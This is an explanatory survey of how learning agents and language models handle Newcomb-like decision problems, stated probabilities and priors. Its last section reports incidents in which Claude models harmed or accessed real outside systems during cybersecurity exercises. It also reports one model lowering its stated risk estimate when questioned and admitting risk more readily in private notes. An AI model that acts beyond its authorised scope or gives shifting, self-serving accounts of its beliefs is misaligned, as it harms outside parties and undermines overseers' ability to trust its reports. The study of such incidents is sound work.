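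An Effective Altruism Forum post, *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, reconsiders steeply falling priors because of Beckstead and Thomas's result. An agent with such a prior can keep its unbounded utility and still refuse the mugger, because it is extremely confident that he is lying or mistaken. The post concedes that some long shots may still be worth taking if the agent's credence falls too slowly, and that the agent may find evidence that it can have very large effects after all.

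## Whether Newcomb-like problems can be learned from experience

Decision theorists usually give the agent a model of its situation and then ask which act is best. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion, objects that we cannot study good choices apart from the learning that produces the model. A causal graph, for instance, is a sensible form for an agent's beliefs only if causal graphs can be learned from observations. A realistic agent facing Newcomb's problem must have learned its assumption about how Omega behaves, normally from a series of events.

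She therefore considers a repeated version of the puzzle. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and comes to favour the actions that have brought high rewards. Kosoy argues that any such program will end up taking one box, because that choice brings the million. Like CDT, these programs treat their own actions as having no causes. They still learn to take one box because the causal relations in a learned model need not be those of physics, and in the program's model taking one box makes the money appear.

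Counterfactual mugging is harder to learn. Suppose Omega tosses a new coin every week. An agent that always refuses gets nothing on heads and loses nothing on tails, just as it would if Omega never paid anyone. An agent that sometimes pays never sees the prize and the payment in the same week, because Omega gives the prize on heads and asks for the payment on tails. Kosoy doubts that an agent could learn from observation that its reward on heads depends on what it would have done on tails.

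Her remedy is to let the agent decide before the toss whether to promise to pay. It can then compare the weeks in which it promised with the weeks in which it did not, and notice that it receives $10,000 on heads only when it has promised.

Demski agrees that learning and decision theory belong together, but he worries that an agent might make foolish commitments before it knows much and suffer from them forever. Kosoy answers that commitments should expire after a finite time. She also isn't convinced that counterfactual mugging is a fair problem, meaning one that every sophisticated agent should be able to solve.

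### Impatient agents and last rounds

Demski also questions whether repetition is enough in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor fills the large box if the agent took one box in the previous round. Taking one box then costs the agent $1,000 now and brings $1,000,000 in the next round. If the agent values a dollar in the next round at γ dollars now, it should take one box when γ is above 0.001. An agent with a γ below 0.001 takes both boxes every time and, after the first round, always finds the large one empty.

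Demski thinks the agent's values don't fully account for what goes wrong here, since the agent can see that it would do better if it predictably took one box. Kosoy replies that if the predictor's first guess does not depend on the agent, an agent this impatient gets more of what it values by taking both boxes. She adds that an agent that starts out ignorant has to care about the distant future, or it has no time to learn.

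Demski then imagines the last Newcomb-like problem an agent will face. No later round gives the agent a reason to leave the $1,000, and a predictor can foresee this. If the agent knows which round is the last, the same reasoning can apply to earlier rounds, working backwards. If the predictor has read the agent's program, it might be right even in the first round.

Kosoy asks how the agent would know that the predictor is accurate. If the agent has met many predictors before, it has already learned that the opaque box tends to be full when it takes only that box. Nozick's original agent has such experience, since the predictor had often predicted its earlier choices. Kosoy's answer helps less when an agent meets a new kind of predictor only once and the stakes are high.

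### Predictors that respond to the policy

Whether repetition teaches an agent to take one box also depends on what the predictor forecasts. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that respond to an agent's policy as well as to its actions. In one example, a self-driving car drives carefully on randomly chosen days. Other drivers treat it the same every day, so careful driving looks good. But once people know that such cars are always careful, they cut the cars off more often.

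The learners in their study are value-based. Such a learner keeps an estimate of the reward from each action, revises it after each trial, and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the small box holds 5 and the large one holds 10 or nothing. The agent takes one box with probability p. The predictor knows p and fills the large box with that same probability. The expected rewards are

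one box: 10p

both boxes: 10p + 5

and the policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10. But for any fixed p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so the learner takes both boxes more often and p falls. Its estimates for the two actions fall too, but the gap stays at 5. If the learner keeps exploring and settles on a policy, it ends up always taking both boxes and earning 5.

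Bell and colleagues prove that a learner can settle only on a strongly ratifiable policy if its reward estimates become accurate whenever its policy settles down and, in the long run, it almost always picks an action with the highest estimate. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward of all those available, given that the agent follows that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, always taking both boxes is the only such policy.

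If the learner may stop exploring, Bell and colleagues can show only that its policy is weakly ratifiable, meaning that all the actions it takes are equally good. Always taking one box meets this condition because it involves only one action. A learner could therefore keep earning 10 if it stopped exploring before discovering that taking both boxes from time to time yields 15.

In most versions of the puzzle, the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy R, and the agent cannot randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee. This makes the puzzle an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. If the large prize is 10 and the small prize is 5, taking one box earns 10R on average and taking both earns 5 + 10 × (1 − R). The learner therefore takes one box if R is above 0.75, which is also the threshold for EDT with these prizes.

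Kosoy's claim about repetition is correct for predictors of this kind. She also recognises that a predictor that responds to the agent's probabilities is much harder to learn about, for reasons similar to those in counterfactual mugging. Bell and colleagues consider the second kind of predictor more realistic for AI systems, which can at least act pseudo-randomly. Someone who has a system's source code may know the probabilities without knowing which action it will take.

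The way a learner explores can reverse the result. The argument above assumes that it tries the less favoured action at random. If it explored on a fixed schedule that the predictor knew, it would get 10 whenever it took one box and 5 whenever it took both, so it would learn to take one. The theorem does not rule this out, because the learner's policy never settles but keeps switching between taking one box with certainty and taking both with certainty.

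A CDT agent that thinks it may be the predictor's copy could also do better than the value-based learner. The forecast here varies smoothly with the agent's policy, so Cooper and colleagues' method for assigning self-locating probabilities applies. Taking one box gains 10 if the agent is the copy and loses 5 if it is the real agent, so an agent that considers the two equally likely takes one box. The value-based learner records rewards only for real choices, so its estimates leave out any effect its policy has on the forecast.

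Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he predicts the man will be. If survival is worth 10 and death 0, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always picks the action it currently rates highest cannot do this, so it keeps switching between the cities. If dying in Aleppo is worth 5, the ratifiable policy is to go there two thirds of the time. In simulations, learners that randomised their choices found this policy reliably, as long as the randomness faded slowly. Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which even these learners never settle.

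A learner could avoid this problem by estimating the value of whole policies. If it compared the average rewards from different values of p, it would find that the average, 5 + 5p, is highest at p = 1. Bell and colleagues mention research on learning these values directly, but consider it unclear how practical this is.

### When the agent's hypotheses leave out the truth

A Bayesian learner instead updates a prior over possible environments and plans with the updated distribution. The usual guarantees for such learners assume realizability, meaning that the prior gives the true environment a nonzero probability. This assumption is doubtful when someone is predicting the agent, because a complete description of a predictor that simulates the agent includes the agent's own reasoning and more.

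A related difficulty in game theory is the grain of truth problem. Each player's prior must give some probability to the strategies the other players actually use, although those players are also learning. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player believes the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and will defect from then on. The best response is a strategy of the same kind, so both players' beliefs can be right. If they also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may be a strategy neither had considered.

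Leike and colleagues construct a much larger class of strategies that contains its own best responses. Their programs can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that consult it. To avoid contradictions, the oracle sometimes answers at random. For example, if a program asks which of two outputs it is less likely to give and then gives that one, the oracle returns each answer half the time.

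*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) found that the 2016 paper had not fully solved the problem as game theorists first posed it. It gives a corrected solution in which Bayesian players of a known repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. But *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) still describes finding a general and natural class of this kind as an open problem. Part of the difficulty may be that an ordinary computer can only approximate a reflective oracle and cannot determine how close the approximation is.

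In another recent proposal, agents predict their own actions along with everything else. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, show that such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents, as in EDT, and so cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation between agents that reason alike was the one kind of problem Kosoy had said she was unsure how to handle. The agent need not learn this similarity entirely from experience. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal prior already favours worlds containing similar agents, because such worlds have shorter descriptions.

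### Priors that prevent exploration

Realizability does not guarantee that a Bayesian agent learns to act well. Leike and Hutter show this with a "dogmatic prior" in a setting where rewards lie between 0 and 1. For any computable policy π and small number ε, the prior gives most of its weight to a "hell" environment. This environment behaves exactly like the agent's ordinary universal mixture of environments as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates from π. The ordinary mixture gets ε times as much weight as the hell environment.

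While the agent follows π, the two hypotheses make the same forecasts, so no observation changes their relative weights. The expected value of departing from π is at most

ε / (1 + ε)

which is less than ε. The agent therefore never departs from π while it expects π to earn more than ε. With ε = 0.01, it is 99% sure that any departure leads to hell, and it follows π whenever it expects at least 1% of the maximum reward.

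In repeated Newcomb's problem, the policy π could be "always take both boxes". If we scale the rewards so that the maximum of 15 becomes 1, the agent still gets one third when the large box is empty. An agent with a prior built around π would never try taking one box, even against a predictor that would reward it every time. Unlike Lizard World, this prior misleads an agent that updates on everything it sees.

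The prior still counts as universal because it gives every computable environment some weight. For ε = 0.01, replacing the ordinary machine with the dogmatic one lengthens descriptions by at most 7 bits, which matters little for forecasting. The agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the truth, but the agent stays wrong about the actions it never takes.

Leike and colleagues extend the example to two learners playing matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Suppose one player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. The player who wins on matches then wins two thirds of the rounds, and the other wins one third. Either could do better by responding to the other's obvious pattern, but with suitable dogmatic priors neither ever tries, even though each player's prior gives some probability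 to the true environment, including the other player.

More exploration can solve the problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) mainly uses Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. Leike proves that the agent's performance approaches that of the best policy. If the environment also lets the agent recover from mistakes, its average loss per step from not knowing the environment shrinks towards zero.

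The assumption that an agent can recover from its mistakes is a strong one. Leike and Hutter note that an agent using a related method explores by taking actions it rates as very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can even meet the usual standard of long-run success by falling into a trap and then doing as well as possible there.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy's alternative is to let hypotheses be incomplete. Infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Diffractor, replaces a single probability distribution with a set of admissible ones. An agent might believe, for example, that at least 60% of one-boxers find the million, and have no opinion about how the predictor works. It values a policy by the worst case within the set:

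V(π) = min E_P[U | π], over all admissible distributions P

and chooses the policy with the highest V. An agent can learn a true statement of this kind even if a full model of the predictor would be too complex for it.

Her main example is a repeated version of XOR blackmail. Suppose a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner will pay. He sends a letter demanding $1,000 in two cases: when there are no termites and the owner will pay, and when there are termites and the owner will refuse.

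An owner who always refuses loses $10,000 per round on average. An owner who always pays has termites just as often and also pays in the 99% of rounds without them, for an average loss of $10,990. But among owners who receive a letter, those who pay never have termites and those who refuse always do. EDT therefore recommends paying, and a learner that compared only the rounds with letters would reach the same conclusion.

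An infra-Bayesian agent can consider two incomplete hypotheses that both fit its observations. The first is that termites occur in 1% of rounds, whatever the agent does about letters. If this is true and the agent refuses to pay, its average loss is at most $10,000. The second is that paying a blackmailer prevents termites. This hypothesis doesn't specify whether a letter will arrive, so its worst case is termites without a letter, a loss of $1,000,000. The agent converges to an average loss of at most $10,000, which it can achieve only by refusing.

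Kosoy now calls the resulting theory disambiguative decision theory. The agent's belief includes a distribution for each policy that Omega might forecast. To evaluate a policy, the agent counts only outcomes consistent with it and takes the largest expected loss. For counterfactual mugging, with losses measured from the best outcome of winning $10,000, the calculation is:

| Policy on tails | Expected loss if Omega forecasts paying | Expected loss if Omega forecasts refusing | Worst case |
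|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050 | 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | 0.5 × $0 = $0 | 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $10,000 = $10,000 | $10,000 |

When the forecast differs from the policy, only the heads outcome counts, because the agent's response to tails would contradict the policy. Paying has the smaller worst-case loss, so the theory recommends it, as UDT does. But the calculation assumes Omega's rule, which the agent still has to learn somehow.

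The problem is harder when the boxes are transparent. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that always takes both boxes will always find the large box empty. An agent that takes both boxes only when the large one is empty may also find it empty. The two policies therefore have the same worst case, and the theory ranks them equally.

If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, with probability ε, repetition breaks the tie. For an agent that would take both, the chance of seeing an empty box n times in a row is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows. After enough rounds, the theory recommends leaving the $1,000, as FDT does. Kosoy thinks it is natural to require this kind of uncertainty, because an agent that observes something it considered impossible should conclude that it is in a different problem.

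### Experiments with a worst-case learner

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, May 2026) presents the first working version of such an agent for simple repeated choices. The agent stores each admissible hypothesis as a weighted probability distribution plus a number b. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent adds their expected value to b instead of discarding it. A plan that looked best before the observation therefore still looks best after it.

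In their most informative experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, called arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no such probability and prepares for the worse of the two cases. An agent's regret is how much lower its expected reward is than that of an agent that knows the true world.

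| Share of worlds that are risky | Bayesian agent's prior for a risky world | Median regret, Bayesian | Median regret, infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. Each such pull then loses an average of 9.6 relative to the safe arm. The infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the trapped arm once, while the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior pulled it about 63 times. In safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent typically chose the worse arm in 99 of 100 pulls, losing 0.4 each time.

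Which agent is better depends on how likely the prior is to be wrong. If we treat the medians as averages, the infra-Bayesian agent does better when the chance of so bad a prior is above about 6%. The comparison doesn't test what happens without realizability, when the prior excludes the true world, because even the badly mistaken Bayesian agent gave the risky world a probability of 1%.

In another test, the arms' reward probabilities were specified only as ranges, 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees a reward probability of at least 0.4. It would keep choosing that arm even if the first repeatedly gave more reward, because an adversary might be setting the probabilities. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were certain of particular probabilities, and they acknowledge that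 a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

Their Newcomb test used prizes of $10 and $1 and a predictor that reads the agent's policy. The agent took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and both when it was below, which is the best policy in each case. But they had given the agent the payoffs and the accuracy, and they state that this leaves "nothing to be learned". With everything known, the worst case is the same as the expected value, so caution seems to play no part. The agent succeeds where a value-based learner would fail because it compares whole policies.

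### Learning the predictor's rule

Theoretical work on learning with incomplete hypotheses has gone further than these experiments. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies repeated choices in which each hypothesis gives every arm a set of possible outcome distributions, and an adversary picks one from the set in each round. Appel and Kosoy renamed these problems robust bandits in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). The learner aims for the best reward it could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices.

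In 2024, Kosoy found a learner for a large class of such problems whose total shortfall from this target grows only as √T over T rounds. Playing 100 times as many rounds therefore cuts the average shortfall per round to about a tenth. That result did not show that a computer could run the learner in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak identify a narrower class for which this is possible, with nearly the same limit on the shortfall. They also show that several slightly broader classes are NP-hard, so an efficient method for them probably doesn't exist.

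Newcomb's problem with a predictor that reads the policy fits the narrower class, if we let the learner's "arm" be its probability p of taking one box. Suppose the predictor's accuracy α is unknown. The probability of a full box is then

(2α − 1) × p + (1 − α)

which is a straight line in p, as Kosoy and Pathak's method requires. With prizes of 10 and 5, the learner can discover from experience that p = 1 is best when α is above 0.75. If its arms were instead the two actions, and its hypotheses had to hold for every possible p, it could count only on the lowest chance of a full box, which is 1 − α. The guaranteed rewards would then be 10 × (1 − α) for one box and 10 × (1 − α) + 5 for both, so it would learn to take both boxes.

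Counterfactual mugging with a new toss each week can be learned in the same way if the agent chooses its probability q of paying before each toss and Omega offers the prize with that probability. The expected prize is $5,000 × q and the expected payment is $50 × q, so the agent can learn that q = 1 is best. However, it has to keep to its choice after seeing tails, which is the commitment Kosoy proposed.

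## Language models: probabilities given in a prompt and expectations learned in training

The learners in the experiments above start with hypotheses or reward estimates that a researcher can write down. A language model has only its learned prior and the words of the prompt, so it matters how much a probability stated in the prompt changes its forecasts.

### Telling a model about a coin and showing it one

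Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested this with a simple stipulation, the bias of a coin. They gave small open models, such as the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, texts like "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and measured the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Across 50 wordings, every model gave "heads" a higher probability than "tails" before it had any information about the coin.

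The researchers then added a sentence saying that the coin landed on heads X% of the time. Base models, trained only to continue text, mostly still gave heads a probability of 60% to 80% whatever X was. Instruction-tuned models, further trained to follow requests, did somewhat better, especially when X was 0 or 100. Size made little difference in a family of models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

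These models learned more about the coin from observed flips than from the written description of it, which they largely ignored. When the text listed the results of earlier flips, as few as three brought Llama's forecasts much closer to the coin's true bias, though even a hundred did not close the gap completely.

They did not weigh the examples quite as Bayes' rule requires. A Bayesian who starts with no opinion about the bias keeps a running count of heads and tails, beginning with one of each, and uses the share of heads as the forecast. Gupta and colleagues fitted a version in which old evidence fades. Before each new flip is added, both counts shrink by a factor γ:

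heads ← γ × heads + (1 if the flip is heads, otherwise 0)

and likewise for tails. With γ = 1 this is the ordinary Bayesian count. The best fit was 0.88 for the base version of Llama 3.1 and 0.47 for the instruction-tuned version. (For another model, Mistral, the order was reversed, with 0.69 for the base version and 0.91 for the tuned one.)

Gupta and colleagues describe the discount as slight and attribute most of the error to poor starting expectations. That description is fair for a γ near 0.9 but hard to accept for one below 0.5. After a long run of heads, a single tail lowers the discounted forecast of heads to γ itself, which is 47% for the tuned Llama. A Bayesian who had seen 100 heads and then one tail would still give heads 98%. If a model discounted a predictor's record as the tuned Llama discounts coin flips, one mistake after 100 correct forecasts would push its estimate of the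 predictor's accuracy below 0.5005, and EDT would then recommend taking both boxes. Nobody has tested this, and a rule fitted to coin flips may not carry over to predictors.

### Reasoning from a prior in the prompt

Those models were small and answered without reasoning first. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested newer ones in *From Prompts to Posteriors* and report in their summary that language models "generally violate Bayes' rule" when they update on evidence in a prompt. This describes models that answer immediately. The same models did far better when they could reason first.

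The main test takes place in an invented branch of biology. The prompt lists eight classes of protein, a prior probability for each, and the exact distributions of results for six possible experiments. The names are made up, so a model cannot recall the answer from its training text. The model chooses an experiment, sees the result, and writes down its new probabilities for the eight classes. It does this six times. A Bayesian program calculates what the probabilities should have been.

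Without reasoning, none of the five models updated accurately. The newer ones often identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability. By the end, the models gave the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than did a Bayesian program that had chosen its own experiments. Three of the models could also write out intermediate steps before answering, and when they did, they came close to the exact probabilities. Their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, did as well as the Bayesian program.

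In a harder version, no formula gives the answer and the probabilities have to be estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this without a hint. It reported made-up results when it could not run a simulation, but with access to Python it wrote a working one and matched the Bayesian program.

The two studies agree about models that answer without reasoning, but they measure different things. Gupta and colleagues looked at what a model expects the next word to be. Filbry and colleagues asked for a calculation in a problem where the prompt supplies the prior and the probability of every result. A model that succeeds at the second task can take a stipulated prior as a premise and work out what follows, which is all that a reader of Newcomb's problem has to do. But it may not expect events to occur at the stipulated rate, just as a person can calculate the odds for a fair coin while suspecting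 that the actual coin is loaded.

Outside such problems, a model also has to judge for itself how much a piece of evidence should count. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested five frontier models on this harder task. The models chose batches of experiments in protein design, catalysis and other fields, and the researchers looked up the results in existing data. The researchers estimated the models' beliefs from both their written reasoning and their choice of experiments.

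Their test relies on the fact that a Bayesian agent can't predict the direction of its next revision from its present beliefs, because if it could foresee that the next observation would raise its estimate, it should already have raised it. The models' revisions were predictable. They moved too far towards the latest data, most of all after the first batch, whether the prompt gave the chemical names or hid all the chemistry. Akke and colleagues also corrected for measurement noise, which would otherwise make even a perfectly rational agent appear to overreact. The tendency resembles the fading evidence in the coin experiment, but in much stronger models that reason before they act.

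Filbry and colleagues report another difficulty, which matters particularly for UDT. They asked models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film's rating passing one threshold or a higher one. In nearly every test where they asked each question in a separate conversation, the model's answers broke a basic rule of probability in more than half of the cases, so someone betting against the model at its own odds could be sure of a profit. When they asked the questions in the same conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of cases and Gemma in one case out of 30. UDT evaluates a policy from a single prior that covers every observation the agent might make. A model that reads about heads in one conversation and tails in another may not use the same prior in both, even if it reasons well within each.

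### What answers to Newcomb questions reveal

The answer "I would take one box" shows what a model favours, or at least what it writes when asked. It does not show whether the model can work out what each decision theory recommends, or whether it would give up $1,000 of real money. The most widely used set of test questions measures stated preferences separately from the ability to work out what each theory recommends. Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues released it in 2024, and researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, now maintain it as a benchmark called DTBench.

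According to the research group Epoch AI, the current version has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of all the questions, 407 test capability and have correct answers, which a second expert has checked. Random guessing on these would score 40%. The other 130 ask about attitudes, for instance whether the model recommends one-boxing. Epoch AI leaves them out of a model's score because they have no correct answer, but records how often the model agrees with EDT.

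The 2024 work found that models that scored better on the capability questions were also more likely to favour one-boxing. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that Anthropic found the same pattern when it evaluated its model Claude Opus 4.7. Clear thinking may lead to EDT, but there are other possible explanations. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test published on LessWrong in 2026, lists several, including that one-boxing may be more common among people who write about decision theory online and that human raters may have preferred answers that sound cooperative. Training by reward does not obviously favour one-boxing, since value-based learners end up taking both boxes when the predictor responds to their policy.

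The questions also provide little evidence of how a model would respond to the other puzzles in this reference. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a LessWrong page about the same Claude model, explains that only a few of the questions, such as those about counterfactual mugging, separate an updateful version of EDT from updateless theories. A model could therefore agree with EDT on nearly every question and still either pay Omega or refuse.

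In the informal test, seven models gave their "personal" answers to Newcomb's problem, and all seven took one box. The author then asked whether they would change their minds if the large prize were $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. DeepSeek assumed a predictor that is right 99% of the time, which makes the large box alone worth $990.99 and both boxes worth $1,010.01. Grok calculated nearly the same figures but still took one box.

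The prompt did not state the predictor's accuracy, so each model had to supply this part of the prior itself, presumably from versions of the puzzle in its training text. With a $1,001 prize, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the predictor is more than about 99.95% accurate, so it favors one box with a perfect predictor but two with a 99% accurate one. Claude Opus 4.5 still chose one box, reasoning that it would get $1,001 instead of $1,000, which is true only if the predictor almost never errs. Its answer may therefore reflect a different assumption about the predictor rather than a different decision theory. A different assumption cannot explain Grok's answer, because Grok had calculated the expected values and chose the option with the lower one.

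The models that answered a follow-up question about the Smoking Lesion all said they would smoke. On the usual account, an EDT agent abstains, so one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in this one looks more like FDT, or like EDT with the tickle defence. But each model was asked each question only a few times, and both puzzles are so well known that a model could give both answers from memory.

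### A stated similarity and the choice it produces

Kundu and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, which resembles Newcomb's problem when the two players think alike. The other player's choice takes the place of the forecast, and cooperating corresponds to not taking the small box. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the other gets nothing.

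The researchers instructed each of nine models to maximise its own points and told it that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own. The prompt defined similarity as how alike the two were in reasoning and reaching conclusions about the same strategic problem. X ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and the researchers sampled each model ten times at each value.

When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time. When the prompt stated a similarity, six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of samples, but never at higher levels. GPT-4o mixed its choices throughout and cooperated only slightly more as the similarity rose.

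GPT 5.4 mini seems to have accepted the stipulation. At 100% similarity, it reasoned that defecting is better whatever the other player does, and that both players will defect because they reason alike. This is CDT's answer, and it would be the same at any other probability.

The models that cooperated had to turn "X% similar" into a probability. In their written reasoning, they usually treated the similarity s as the probability that the other player makes the same choice, and assumed that the other player otherwise decides independently, normally by defecting. Cooperating is then worth 2s and defecting is worth 1, so EDT recommends cooperating when s is above 50%. A few answers were based instead on the assumption that a player who does not match always makes the opposite choice. Defecting is then worth s + 3(1 − s), and the threshold rises to 75%.

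Kundu and colleagues also raised the benefit of having a cooperative partner, and the two readings then give very different thresholds:

| Points each if both cooperate | Points for a lone defector | Threshold if the other player otherwise decides independently | Threshold if the other player otherwise does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 6 | 20% | 60% |
| 10 | 11 | 10% | 55% |

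With the higher payoffs, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B almost always cooperated once the similarity reached 10% to 30%. This fits the first reading and rules out the second as their usual reading. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10, which does not change the thresholds, made no real difference. These models were responding to the numbers roughly as an EDT agent would.

The models also responded to the wording. Describing two agents as 30% different should mean the same as describing them as 70% similar. But when the prompt described agents by their difference, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was 0%, and Claude Haiku never cooperated. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated in some samples when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

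Most worryingly, Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated more as the score rose even when the prompt said that it came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which give no information about how either agent decides. In the same condition, DeepSeek and Gemma mostly disregarded the score, but they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when it was 100%. The newer models that acted on this irrelevant score made the opposite mistake to the small models in the coin experiment, which had ignored a number that should have changed their forecasts.

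A genuine score has a milder form of the same problem. Two models that agree on 95% of personality questions may not have a 95% chance of making the same choice in this game, just as a predictor's accuracy among strangers may not be its accuracy for one participant. When Kundu and colleagues based the score on how often two models gave the same answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, the models almost always defected and averaged 1.02 points. When each model instead judged the similarity itself, after reading the other's answers and explanations on the same test, the average was 1.62. It was 1.73 when the score was based on measured agreement on moral dilemmas. How much the models cooperated thus depended on the choice of measure, although the game and the players were the same.

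The models were playing only for points, so nobody lost anything when a model chose badly. The prompt described the game in full, and the models had every reason to believe the description.

### When the stipulation is false

Unlike the description in a puzzle, which is true by stipulation, the description in a prompt may be wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models harmed or gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts described a fictional target and said that the model was in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration error had left the model connected to the internet, so the problem was badly miscalibrated in Demski's terms.

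Anthropic examined one run, by Claude Mythos 5, in particular detail. It showed each piece of output the model had received, without the preceding text, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet for only three actions, about 1% of the total. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation for 72% of actions and did not raise the question for the other 27%.

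Any agent that trusted the prompt would show some of this gap, because the separate copies had not read that the exercise was a simulation. If an agent starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, an observation twice as likely on the real internet still leaves it 98% sure. Ten such observations, if independent, would make it about 91% sure that the internet was real. But these observations were not independent, because a sufficiently detailed simulation would produce all of them. The model reasoned this way explicitly, writing at one point that it was in "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". No evidence could count against such a simulation, just as none could count against the God who never intervenes on Earth. The agent could only have doubted from the start that anyone would build one so complete.

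Other findings are harder to excuse in this way. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to a plan, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. That figure fell to about 15% over the next 200 or so actions and later came close to zero, even as evidence for a real connection grew. In one exchange, the model put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was continuing, given that probability, it lowered the figure to 1% or 2%, although it had learned nothing new about the target. It also admitted possible harm more often when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read (27% against 13%).

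Even a 5% probability that the target was real should have affected what the model did. At those odds, continuing is worthwhile only if the harm to a real target would be less than 19 times the benefit of finishing an exercise, and that benefit is very small. To test whether the model's beliefs affected its actions, Anthropic edited the evidence and ran the model again from the same points. At one of them, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs in both conditions. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from pursuing its original plan.

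In July, Anthropic said these incidents happened because the models believed they were in a simulation. It now says it should not have drawn so strong a conclusion from the models' own statements. The same caution applies to a model's answers about Newcomb's problem. Mythos 5's stated probabilities changed both with and without changes in the evidence, and they were a poor guide to its next action in either case.

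The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. It was therefore mistaken about what it had permission to do. An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was using a full replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but in most of Anthropic's reruns it carried on.

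These results seem to conflict with those of Akke and colleagues, whose models gave new data too much weight. One difference is that their data answered the question the models were working on, while the evidence in the incidents undermined the premise of the task. Another experiment suggests that recent text had a strong influence here too. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three more of its own steps came after the reminder. By the end of a long run, most of the recent text was the model's own reasoning, including repeated claims that nothing was real.

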